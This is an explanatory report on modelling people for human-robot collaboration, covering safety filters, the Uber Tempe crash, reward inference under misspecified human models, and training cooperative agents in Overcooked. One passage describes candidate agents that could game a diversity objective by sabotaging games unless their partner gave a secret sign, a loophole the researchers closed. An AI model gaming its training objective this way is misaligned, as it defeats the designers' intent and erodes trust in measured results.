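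Li and colleagues prove that this keeps the person safe with a chosen probability for the entire operation, however long it lasts. The chance of failure doesn't build up as it did over the 100 steps, because the proof assumes that the person always moves in the same way given the same positions of hand and robot. The robot then has only one unknown to learn, the rule that links positions to movements. If its error bounds contain the true rule everywhere, every step is safe. The chance that they don't is unaffected by the length of the operation.

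The assumption is strong. A worker violates it by reaching left from a position in the morning and right from the same position in the afternoon. The proof also requires human movement to remain smooth during a collision. Li and colleagues consider this second assumption valid in practice if the robot moves slowly and yields when pushed.

In their experiments, the team also replaced the proven error bounds with bounds of two standard deviations, because the proven bounds were too cautious for the robot to finish its tasks under uncertainty. The theorem doesn't cover the replacement bounds. This version caused no unsafe collisions in simulations of 15 kinds of human behaviour, but neither did a version that had to avoid all contact.

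The team then had a real robot pull a sleeveless jacket onto one person's arm. Because the armhole is small, the gripper had to stay within a set distance of the arm. The robot made one run under each condition:

| Greatest distance allowed | Harmless contact permitted | All contact avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | 29.3 s | 223.5 s |
| 8.5 cm | 23.2 s | 87.0 s |
| 9 cm | 22.6 s | 25.8 s |

Permitting contact saved over three minutes in the tightest case, but one more centimetre of room removed almost all of the advantage. The method is therefore most useful when the person and robot have very little space between them. The planner assumed that the person's elbow stayed straight and their shoulder didn't move.

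At the gearbox bench, the same approach could let the arm brush a worker's fingers while it hands over a gear. But the formula contains only speeds, masses and bounce, so it doesn't account for sharp tools or trapped hands.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline from the car's own data:

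| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |

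*Blind Spot*, a news summary of the crash, reports that Herzberg was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, and that the software planned to steer around her as if she were standing still. According to Smart Cities Dive, the software detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still about 110 m away, and the system reported no sensor faults, so the sensors weren't the main problem. The software kept tracking her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

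That classification error made the prediction wrong. The software predicted each object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time it changed the class, it discarded the past positions, so it kept treating a woman steadily crossing the road as a new object with no history. Extending her sideways movement would probably have shown that she was heading into the car's lane, however the software classified her.

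Uber's software gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk, so it had no built-in assumption that someone would cross where Herzberg did. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg consistently. Smart Cities Dive's explanation of the crash, that Uber hadn't programmed the car to react to jaywalkers, is therefore partly right.

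Pandya and Liu's filter would also fail if the tracker discarded a person's history. Suppose a worker's hand is 1 m from a stationary robot arm and approaching at 0.8 m/s, which makes φ 0.15. If the tracker has just relabelled the hand as a new, stationary object, the filter calculates φ as −0.65 and lets any command through.

Uber's braking policy was a separate failure. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Under those limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 m to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before reaching Herzberg. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have been just early enough. At 1.2 seconds, the car could no longer stop within the limits, but it could still have slowed down.

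Instead, the software suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator. If a collision was still unavoidable afterwards, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, so one second of such braking would have taken about 20 mph off its speed.

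Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its software was driving. After the crash, Uber made both available again, changed its software to keep an object's history when the object is reclassified, and allowed maximum braking to reduce the force of a crash. Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019).

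The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. Uber's emergency plan also relied on a model of a person, since it assumed that someone who rarely has to intervene will keep paying attention. The NTSB calls the loss of attention in such a job automation complacency and found that Uber had done too little to prevent it. Fortune reports that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one.

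## How wrong are inferred preferences when the robot misjudges how people choose?

A worker's choices reveal only the product of β and the difference in value between the options. For the worker at the gearbox bench who reaches left 73 times in 100, that product is 1. If the true β is 1 but the robot's designers expected a more consistent worker and set β to 5, the robot infers a difference of 0.2 instead of 1.

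This mistake is harmless as long as the robot only predicts reaches. The robot multiplies 5 by 0.2, gets 1, and correctly predicts a 73% chance that the worker reaches for the left bin. It also correctly infers which bin the worker prefers. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved more generally that, under the noisily rational model, a wrong β never changes how the inferred reward function ranks possible policies.

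The mistake matters when the robot weighs the worker's preference against something else. Suppose the arm could save time worth 0.5 on the same scale by working over the left bin, which would force the worker to use the right one. The worker would lose 1, so the arm should stay away, but a robot that estimates the loss at 0.2 will work there anyway.

Another thousand reaches only make the robot more certain of 0.2. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for people whose choices are either more random or less random than the robot assumes. Their limit on the resulting loss grows with the square of the relative mismatch, so it is four times as high for a 20% error in β as for a 10% error. No number of demonstrations removes the loss. The result applies to a robot that chooses partly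 at random, with probabilities based on the inferred values. A robot that always took the highest-ranked action would avoid this loss.

### Small errors in the form of the model

Often no value of β fits the person. The model is then *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters describes the real person. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), for example, uses the noisily rational model for people who steer a robot together with its software. The model scores each action by how much closer it brings the robot to the goal, minus the effort. A user who first steers around an obstacle may therefore appear to be heading for a different goal.

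Every human model is misspecified to some degree, so designers need to know whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred preference. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two theorems about this for a robot that picks the reward function under which the demonstrations are most probable. In both, the model's error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the assumed and true probabilities of each action, which is zero when they match and grows as they differ.

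The first theorem shows that, however small the error in the robot's model of how people choose, there is a possible person for whom the robot infers a badly wrong reward. Suppose a worker can set a housing down anywhere on a bench one metre long. The worker prefers the left end, but has a quirk about one spot at the right end, a thousandth of a millimetre wide. The worker is 1,000 times as likely to place a housing there as on an average spot of that width. About one housing in 1,000 lands there, so a model without the quirk is almost perfect. But if the robot's only recording shows that placement, the robot infers that the worker prefers the right end.

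Hong and colleagues put the squared error at more than half the square of the widest gap between any two allowed rewards. That is slightly too strong, because an inferred value in the middle of the range is at most half that gap from the truth. A quarter of the squared gap always holds, and that is still a huge error.

The theorem's construction is adversarial because it defines a hypothetical person after the recordings are fixed, with quirks exactly where the recorded actions are. A real worker's quirks don't depend on which reaches the robot recorded. The hypothetical person's most likely action is the recorded one, but very slightly different placements are far less likely, which is odd behaviour for a human hand.

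The second theorem rules out such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, to curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The fit then gets steadily worse on both sides of the best-fitting reward, and a small error in the model can't move that best fit far:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average KL divergence

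Suppose the left bin is really better by 0.66. The noisily rational model with β = 1 then predicts that the worker will reach left 66% of the time. But the worker also has a habit of going left, which has the same effect as adding 0.33 to the difference and raises the share to 73%. The robot mistakes the habit for preference and infers a difference of 1, overestimating it by about a third of a point. The KL divergence between the actual and predicted choice probabilities is 0.011. If the robot considers differences from −3 to 3, c is about 0.033, and the theorem limits the squared error to 60 × 0.011, or about 0.7. The limit on the error itself is therefore about 0.8, well above the actual error.

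The guarantee weakens quickly for people with strong preferences. If the range runs from −6 to 6, the factor 2 ÷ c rises from 60 to over 1,100. This is because a worker goes left almost every time whether the difference is 5 or 6, so the choices barely distinguish the two.

The condition can also fail altogether. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as the reward parameter rises, it doesn't become attractive again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of nine squares, where moving up from the centre is best if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A robot that sees someone move up could infer either a low value or a high one, and a slight error in its model of how people choose may change the inference from one to the other.

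### What the simulations and the human data showed

Hong and colleagues then tested whether ordinary biases cause large errors. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 points, with lava on the way, or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated that chance, and others cared too little about later rewards. The robot assumed people had neither bias and had to infer the goal's value. Its estimate was close to the true value when the person behaved much as its model predicted.

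The team found the same in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer the pad's position from how the player flew. Some simulated players misjudged the strength of the engines, and others had finished only part of their training. The team also had ten people play a simplified version and trained a network to imitate them all. These people handled gravity poorly and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the team shifted the robot's model of the player from near-perfect play towards the imitated human play, the error in the inferred position shrank.

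This is encouraging, but the test was mild. The robot had only one number to infer, and its model was improved by mixing in the behaviour it was meant to explain. Engineers who refine a human model don't know the right answer in advance and may fix one bias while overlooking another. The partly trained players also didn't improve during the test. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling imperfect people likewise treats their behaviour as fixed over time. That assumption poorly describes new workers, who are still learning the job in their first week.

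Skalse and Abate (2024) make the strongest challenge to the optimistic reading in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object to measuring the reward error as a squared distance. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing what a person should do, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but favour opposite behaviour. They add that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists in practice, and that they leave open how often log-concavity holds.

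Skalse and Abate measure error with a distance between reward functions that is 0 when the two rank all policies in the same order and is never more than 1. By this measure, a wrong β causes no error. But if the robot is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts later rewards, or about how actions change the situation, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

For example, suppose a reward function includes 100 points for picking up a screw and −101.01 points for placing it one step later. For someone who values a reward one step away at 99% of its size, the two cancel out, since 0.99 × 101.01 is 100. They then don't affect behaviour, so a robot can't tell from watching whether the reward function includes them. For someone who values it at 98%, the pair is worth about 1 point, as much as the difference between the two bins. Larger cancelling amounts produce larger errors.

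A real worker is unlikely to have such a reward function. A robot that considers only a few sensible features, such as the length of a reach, might exclude these cases, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards could weaken their results. But the restriction only helps if the true reward is among those that remain.

Hong and colleagues' finding that a small error in the discount rate changes behaviour only a little seems to contradict this. But their formula guarantees little in practice. In their grid worlds, which have five actions and a 3-point goal, it limits the KL divergence to 1,500 for discount rates of 98% and 99%, which allows almost any behaviour. The reassuring evidence therefore comes from their experiments, in which the errors were small.

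### Assuming the wrong bias

Hong and colleagues mainly study what happens as a model gets close to the truth. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied robots whose models were further off. They simulated people with several known biases, such as optimism, loss aversion and short-sightedness, and had a robot infer their rewards using either the correct model or the noisily rational one.

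Using the wrong model of the person harmed the robot's inferences far more than the person's bias did. Sometimes the robot would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its initial belief. In one example, a person goes to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good. At the bench, it might conclude that a worker likes the screws in the nearest bin when the worker hasn't thought about the next ten reaches.

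When the robot had the correct model of how a person chose, some biases made the person's preferences easier to infer. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver with one of four possible reward functions, so a robot that learned nothing would give the true one a probability of 25%. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four reward functions led to much the same merge between two cars, and the robot's probability for the true one stayed at about 25%. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, a strong preference for speed led them to overtake off the road. The robot's typical probability for the true reward function then rose to about 50%, because the driver's mistake was evidence of what they wanted.

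In many of the simulations, a robot that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. But all the biased people were simulated, each with one bias at a time, and a designer watching a real worker isn't told which bias the worker has.

### Overlooked options and overlooked features

A robot can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer a preference for flashy packaging and high prices.

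Suppose the left bin at the bench is empty and the robot doesn't know it. A worker who prefers the left bin has to reach right every time. The robot starts out believing the worker is equally likely to be one of two types, one who values the left bin more by 1 and one who values the right bin more by 1. With β = 1, after three reaches to the right, the robot is wrongly 95% certain that the worker prefers the right bin.

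Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grid worlds. They measured *regret*, which here means how much less reward the robot gets than one that knows the person's real options. Negative regret means the error happened to help.

| Robot's list compared with the person's real options | Best option open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
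| Partly different | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Partly different | No | 2.06 |

The worst case in the last row had a regret of 24.7. The person could choose only among bad options and picked the least bad, but that option was the worst on the robot's list. The robot concluded that the person wanted the opposite of what they wanted.

Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest giving the robot a long list of options, and the bench example shows why this can help. Suppose the robot's list also includes a third bin, to the right of the other two and equally spaced. The right bin is now the middle option for both types of worker, who would each choose it 24% of the time. After three reaches to the right bin, the robot's belief is still at 50%. The robot has learned nothing about the worker, but without the third bin on its list it would have come to believe the opposite of the truth.

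People also overlook task features they care about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the distance or was too busy to control it.

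Merker and colleagues model this with a separate β for each feature. A wrong β can then change the inferred ranking, which it can't do when all features share one β. Suppose a person cares equally about keeping a cup upright and keeping it away from other people, but attends to distance only a tenth as closely. A robot that assumes one β for all features will give distance a tenth of its proper weight. It may then carry the cup close to someone's body to keep it slightly more upright.

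The proposed remedy is for the robot to find the features that vary most across the demonstrations, name them and ask for new demonstrations. A study with 12 people and a real robot arm tested these requests. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards, new demonstrations improved the robot's result by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature. They made it worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it only showed what it had learned so far. The effect is clear but small. The robot always named the correct feature, so this test didn't show whether it could find the feature by itself.

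*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, which learn from people's comparisons of their answers. It varies β to give less weight to comparisons that are likely to be biased.

### A robot that expects people to avoid risk

Robots have successfully allowed for at least one bias, people's attitude to risk. The noisily rational model always predicts that people are most likely to choose the option with the highest expected reward, so it can't describe people who usually prefer a guaranteed outcome with a slightly lower expected reward. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, replaced it with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics that adjusts both rewards and probabilities to match how people perceive them.

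In the main experiment, a person and a robot arm stacked cups into one of two towers. The stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. The unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Because that average is one point higher, the noisily rational model predicts that more than half of people will choose the unstable tower for any β above zero.

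Prospect theory can predict the opposite because it assumes that the felt value of a gain grows more slowly than the gain itself. If each reward counts as its value to the power of 0.88, the certain 20 points feel like 14.0. The 105 points feel like 60.1, and a 20% chance of them is worth 12.0, so the theory predicts that people choose the stable tower. The theory can also give small probabilities extra weight, which would make the gamble more attractive again. Kwon and colleagues therefore fitted its parameters to people's choices.

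Fifty people answered an online survey about the towers, and most chose the stable one. Ten others then built towers with a real Fetch robot, once with each model after ten practice rounds. They built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisily rational model predicted the unstable one, so the robot often reached for the cup its partner wanted and had to replan. With the risk-aware model, the team finished significantly faster and the arm travelled a significantly shorter distance. Participants also rated the risk-aware robot as more efficient, though their preference for working with it fell just short of statistical significance.

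A robot that counted which tower people usually build would have done equally well here, but a model of risk is more useful when the points and odds change. Kwon and colleagues tested this with 17 people in two maze games. They fitted the model to each person's choices in one game and used it to predict that person's choices in the other. The risk-aware model again predicted better overall. It also had to account for risk-seeking, since 12 of the 17 people tried for a 5% chance of 25 points when they could have had 2 for certain.

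The method adds parameters, which a robot may fit badly if it has little data. The robot also needs to know the rewards and probabilities that the person faces. The researchers set both in the cup task, but a robot at a real bench would have to estimate how likely a worker thinks it is that a stack of housings will topple.

### When a wrong preference becomes a physical hazard

Kwon and colleagues describe the risk-aware robot as safer, but they measured safety by the length of the arm's path. A longer path suggests that the robot got in its partner's way more often. It doesn't show how close the arm came to a hand, how fast it was moving or whether it touched anyone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a wrong preference wastes time, but weak evidence about injuries.

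If a separate safeguard, such as a protective distance, works regardless of the preference the robot has inferred, a wrong inference only wastes time. The robot may offer the wrong gear, but the worker is no closer to harm.

The same error is dangerous when the robot uses the preference to decide where it may move. Suppose someone refills the empty left bin after the robot has become 95% certain that the worker prefers the right one. The robot now predicts that the worker will reach left 29% of the time, but the worker actually does so 73% of the time. If the robot works on the left because it predicts fewer reaches there, most reaches will go towards its arm. A safety filter that uses the same wrong preference may wrongly predict that the hand will turn away, and so brake too late.

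A robot may also learn how much clearance to keep as one of several preferences, as with the coffee cup. It can then predict the person's movements perfectly and still pass too close, because it has learned that closeness hardly matters. Its designers can prevent this by setting a minimum distance outside the reward function, where a careless demonstration can't reduce it.

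## Why do agents trained with artificial partners fail with people?

A robot that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than any worker could give it. Many researchers therefore train its software in simulation with an artificial partner. The simplest partner is a copy of the software, a method called *self-play*. Self-play has produced programs that beat professional players at Go and StarCraft, but programs trained this way often cooperate badly with people.

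Suppose the gearbox arm practises handing over gears to a simulated copy of itself. The giver can open its gripper after half a second of contact, or wait until it feels a pull. The receiver can hold still until the gripper opens, or pull straight away. Only two of the four combinations work:

| | Receiver holds still | Receiver pulls straight away |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper opens after half a second | Works | Receiver's hand jerks back when the gripper opens |
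| Gripper opens when it feels a pull | Both keep holding the gear | Works |

Two copies that practise together settle on one of the working combinations, and chance events early in training determine which one. The result is a *convention*, which *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) defines as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. Both conventions earn the maximum reward, so training doesn't push the copies to learn the other one. If the arm is then paired with a worker who holds still, each waits for the other to act first, and neither lets go.

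If separate training runs are equally likely to end in either convention, two arms from different runs match only half the time, though each works perfectly with its own copy. With ten equally good conventions, they would match one time in ten. *When Will You Hand It Over?* (2026) found that a self-play handover policy can also fail just because an unfamiliar partner starts moving at a different time. Its remedy was to vary the training partner's starting time without telling the robot.

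This problem matters much less in competitive games, because an opponent's mistakes help the agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses a move worth 8 points if its partner also plays perfectly, but it gets only 1 if the partner makes a mistake, which hurts them both.

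### The Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it, which earns the pair 20 points. The researchers used five kitchens, including one where the cooks easily block each other and one where neither can finish a soup alone.

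The researchers recorded about 16 games between two people for each kitchen and split them into two sets. They trained a separate network on each set to imitate its players. The first network served as a training partner, and the second stood in for a new person during tests.

Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled to match even a network that simply imitated people. Agents from a small population that had trained together had the same problem. An agent that learned by trial and error with the first human model did much better, even though that model was crude and could get stuck walking into things.

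The advantage was smaller with real people. Sixty participants each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the other two. Overall, its lead over both was statistically significant. But the researchers had left out 41 games, including many in which people deliberately got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, its lead over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Workers may well test a new robot the same way, so the weaker result is probably the better guide to a workplace.

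People also made up for the agents' faults. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually moved as if everyone would walk in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In a cramped kitchen, the agents always carried soup out by the same route, even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to stay clear. The team's score therefore reflects adjustments that only the person made.

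Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, made such adjustments easier. They trained a separate network to predict an agent's next moves and showed the predictions as arrows on the player's screen. Teams scored higher with the arrows, and the agent didn't have to change.

A slightly wrong human model can also do harm. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that worked well with an exact model of the stand-in. When it used the other human model, the planner and the stand-in often repeated the same moves until the game ended. Both always took their most likely action, so neither broke the loop by chance.

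### Better training partners

An agent trained with a model of recorded play will do well with new people if they resemble the recorded ones and don't change their behaviour in response to the agent. Both assumptions are doubtful. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* that networks trained on the Overcooked recordings reproduce only a narrow range of the ways people play.

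Another method, *fictitious co-play*, needs no recordings. Engineers run self-play many times from different random starts and keep the finished agents along with earlier, less skilled versions of each. A new agent then trains with partners drawn from this pool and has to work out from each partner's moves how to coordinate with that partner. The method assumes that people try to maximise the game's score, with varying skill.

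The less skilled versions matter because people make mistakes. In *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), ten people played a collaboration game with several robot policies. One policy allowed for only a few high-quality human actions, and it got stuck in a loop when a player had to go back to the toolbox to correct a mistake. None of the players chose this policy when asked which one they felt comfortable with.

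Random starts don't guarantee varied partners, however. *PopGen* (2026) found that most partners in self-play and fictitious co-play pools concentrated on fetching onions in Overcooked. Agents trained by either method scored zero with their worst partners. An average score over many partners can hide such a failure, which matters if one worker in fifty behaves like the worst partner.

Sarkar and colleagues argue that training partners should be incompatible with one another, not just different. Two cooks who walk around a counter by different routes can still work together, so training with both adds little. They therefore look for a new partner that scores well with a copy of itself and badly with every earlier partner. If a candidate scores 200 points with its copy and 195 with an existing partner, it adds almost nothing. If it scores 200 with its copy but only 20 with the most compatible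 existing partner, it probably uses a new strategy.

This rule has a loophole, because a candidate can score badly with others by sabotaging the game whenever its partner fails to give a secret sign, such as picking up a plate from an odd place. The researchers closed the loophole by starting some practice games with a mixture of partners and then switching to the candidate's own copy without notice, so a candidate that had begun to sabotage the game would hurt its own score. In a test with real users, an agent trained with the resulting pool outscored agents trained by self-play and by a method that only made partners act differently.

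### The spoiled tomato soup

Even a varied pool of partners can omit an ordinary human preference. Yu and colleagues built a kitchen with two recipes, three-onion soup and three-tomato soup. The tomatoes are far from the pot, so onion soup earns points faster, and every partner in the fictitious co-play pool learned to cook only onion soup. When a person who prefers tomatoes starts a tomato soup, the agent trained with that pool adds an onion, and the soup earns no points.

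To fix this, the researchers give some training partners hidden preferences. Each of these partners maximises its own reward, a weighted sum of events such as picking up a tomato or serving a soup, with randomly chosen weights. One partner may get points for handling tomatoes and another for putting dishes on counters. The agent being trained still tries to maximise the game's score, so it has to learn how to help partners that are rewarded for something else.

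The table compares this method with fictitious co-play and two variants with a more varied pool. The scores come from games with a program that only adds tomatoes. The other columns show how often the agent added the wrong or right ingredient to a partly filled tomato pot when it played with people.

| Training partners | Score with tomato-only program | Wrong additions per game | Right additions per game |
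|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 15.6 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Pool with more varied actions | 20.1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Pool with more varied paths | 23.3 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Partners with hidden preferences | 277.9 | 0.21 | 1.41 |

The new agent still spoiled some soups, but it was the only agent that ever helped with one. It also did about as well as the others when people preferred onions, scoring 340 points against 344 for fictitious co-play. The study split 60 volunteers into five groups, one for each kitchen, so the figures for this kitchen come from only about a dozen people.

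Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it a best choice. This is a weak result, because any way of playing is a best choice if the reward is always zero. The theorem also doesn't cover people who adapt to the agent. In practice, the method depends on which events the designer lists. If nobody lists "keeps one screw ahead of the drill" as an event, random weights are unlikely to produce a partner who works that way.

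### Is Overcooked a test of coordination?

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) challenged the benchmark behind most of this research. They suspected that agents fail with new partners mainly because those partners lead them into unfamiliar situations, a form of covariate shift. An agent that knows how to make soup may still freeze because someone has left a plate on an unusual counter.

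To test this, they trained ten agents separately in each kitchen. In a second version, they regularly let the agents play one another and saved every tenth situation. Each agent still practised only with a copy of itself, but then started its games from the saved situations.

| Kitchen | With own copy | With other agents | With other agents, after practice from saved situations |
|---|---|---|---|
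| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In two kitchens there was no problem to solve. In the other three, practice from the saved situations recovered most of the lost points, even though the agents never trained with a different partner. The table makes it much more plausible that the human model in Carroll and colleagues' experiments helped mainly by exposing the agent to more situations, an explanation they had considered but thought unlikely.

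The test was somewhat biased toward this explanation, because the saved situations came from earlier versions of the same agents that later served as test partners, and a real person would create different situations. Even after the extra practice, agents still scored lower with other partners than with their own copies, by 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit, so incompatible habits may account for part of the gap.

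Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens in which familiarity with more situations isn't enough. In some, only one cook can see which recipe to make and has to let the other know. Self-play agents invented signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, that meant nothing to other agents. In one of these kitchens, they scored 145 points with their own copies and −81 with other agents, a negative score that was possible because wrong soups lose points. Practice from saved situations raised the score with other agents only to −55. Agents trained with fictitious co-play scored 6 with other agents, but only 35 with their own copies.

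Both problems can arise at the gearbox bench. A misplaced screw bin is an unfamiliar situation for the arm, and the worker may know which gearbox comes next when the arm doesn't. More varied practice should help with the bin, but the arm also needs a way to learn which gearbox comes next without relying on a private signal.

These scores come from agents playing one another, and a method that ranks first there may not rank first with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), which builds training partners with humanlike limits on perception and movement, lists whether the rankings hold with people as a question for a planned study.

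### Varying the kitchen and the partner

If unfamiliar situations cause much of the trouble, an agent could train in many kitchens. An earlier method does this with self-play alone, on the assumption that the agent will lose habits that work in only one kitchen and that the general habits it keeps will also work with people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined training in many kitchens with a varied pool of partners, in a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play.

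Six agents first learn by self-play in thousands of computer-generated kitchens, and the team saves early, middle and late versions of each. A new agent then trains with these saved versions as partners, also in generated kitchens.

The new agent also has to predict the next state of the game. A network condenses what has happened so far into a list of numbers and uses this list, together with the agent's own next action, to make the prediction. The training objective is:

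average score − λ × prediction loss

The constant λ sets how much prediction counts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct next state. If that probability was 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if it was 90%, the loss is 0.11. The agent knows its own action and soon learns the rules of the kitchen, so the remaining uncertainty is mainly about the partner's action. The network can reduce its loss further only by learning to anticipate the partner. It therefore learns a partner model, although nobody gives it one or labels the partner's intentions.

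A simpler game, in which both players must meet at one of two goals, showed why the team varied both the partners and the surroundings. Agents trained with the goals in fixed places failed when the goals moved. The self-play agent trained with many goal positions could handle new positions, but with a new partner as well, it scored only about half as much as the agent trained with the combined method. Varying the surroundings alone had not stopped it from forming conventions.

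In the human test, 73 people each played one short game with each of six agents, in random order, in either the Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit kitchen. Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher than the other five agents, even though it had never seen the test kitchen and four of them had trained in it. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. Because each person played only one short game with each agent, the test measured how well the agents work with strangers and doesn't show what happens after both partners have had weeks to form habits.

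Prediction seems to contribute to the result. Agents without it scored clearly lower with unfamiliar artificial partners, though the team didn't repeat this comparison with people. The full agent predicted people's movements better than chance. The researchers could also use its internal numbers to estimate a partner's skill, and the estimates loosely matched how much experience people said they had. The agent put its onion in the nearest pot when its artificial partner was skilled, relying on the partner to add the last one, but walked to a pot that needed only one more onion when the partner was unskilled.

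Zhang and colleagues report that the learned model still captures general skill better than what a particular partner is about to do. A safety filter at the bench needs to predict the next action more, because a worker's overall skill can't be used to predict which bin their hand will reach for in the next half second.

### From game scores to physical robots

In Overcooked, two cooks who try to enter the same square both stay where they are. If a team earns 200 points in 400 steps, a collision that wastes one step loses about half a point. An agent trained on this score has little reason to avoid collisions, and may even gain from them if people learn to give way. The game has no speed, force or injury, so a high score is evidence only of coordination. A robot arm with the same habits as the agents in the ring-shaped kitchen would keep pushing into the worker's space.

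Few researchers have tried these training methods on physical robots with people. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) notes that work on populations of partners has stayed in simulated games and often includes no human test. In *i-Sim2Real* (2022), a robot practised table tennis in simulation with a rough model of human play, based on real recordings, and could then keep up rallies with amateurs. But the robot and the person stand at opposite ends of a table, so the test shows little about working within arm's reach.

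*Physical Contracts for Plug-Compatible Human-Humanoid Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest physical test of training with artificial partners. A Unitree G1 humanoid learned in simulation to move large objects with another carrier, which either followed a script or was a second learning agent that adapted to the robot. The team then stopped all learning and replaced the simulated carrier with a person, using motion capture to supply the same kind of data as the simulation.

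| Task | Trained with scripted carrier | Trained with learning carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing and turning an object | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Carrying through tight spaces | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Carrying a very long object | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

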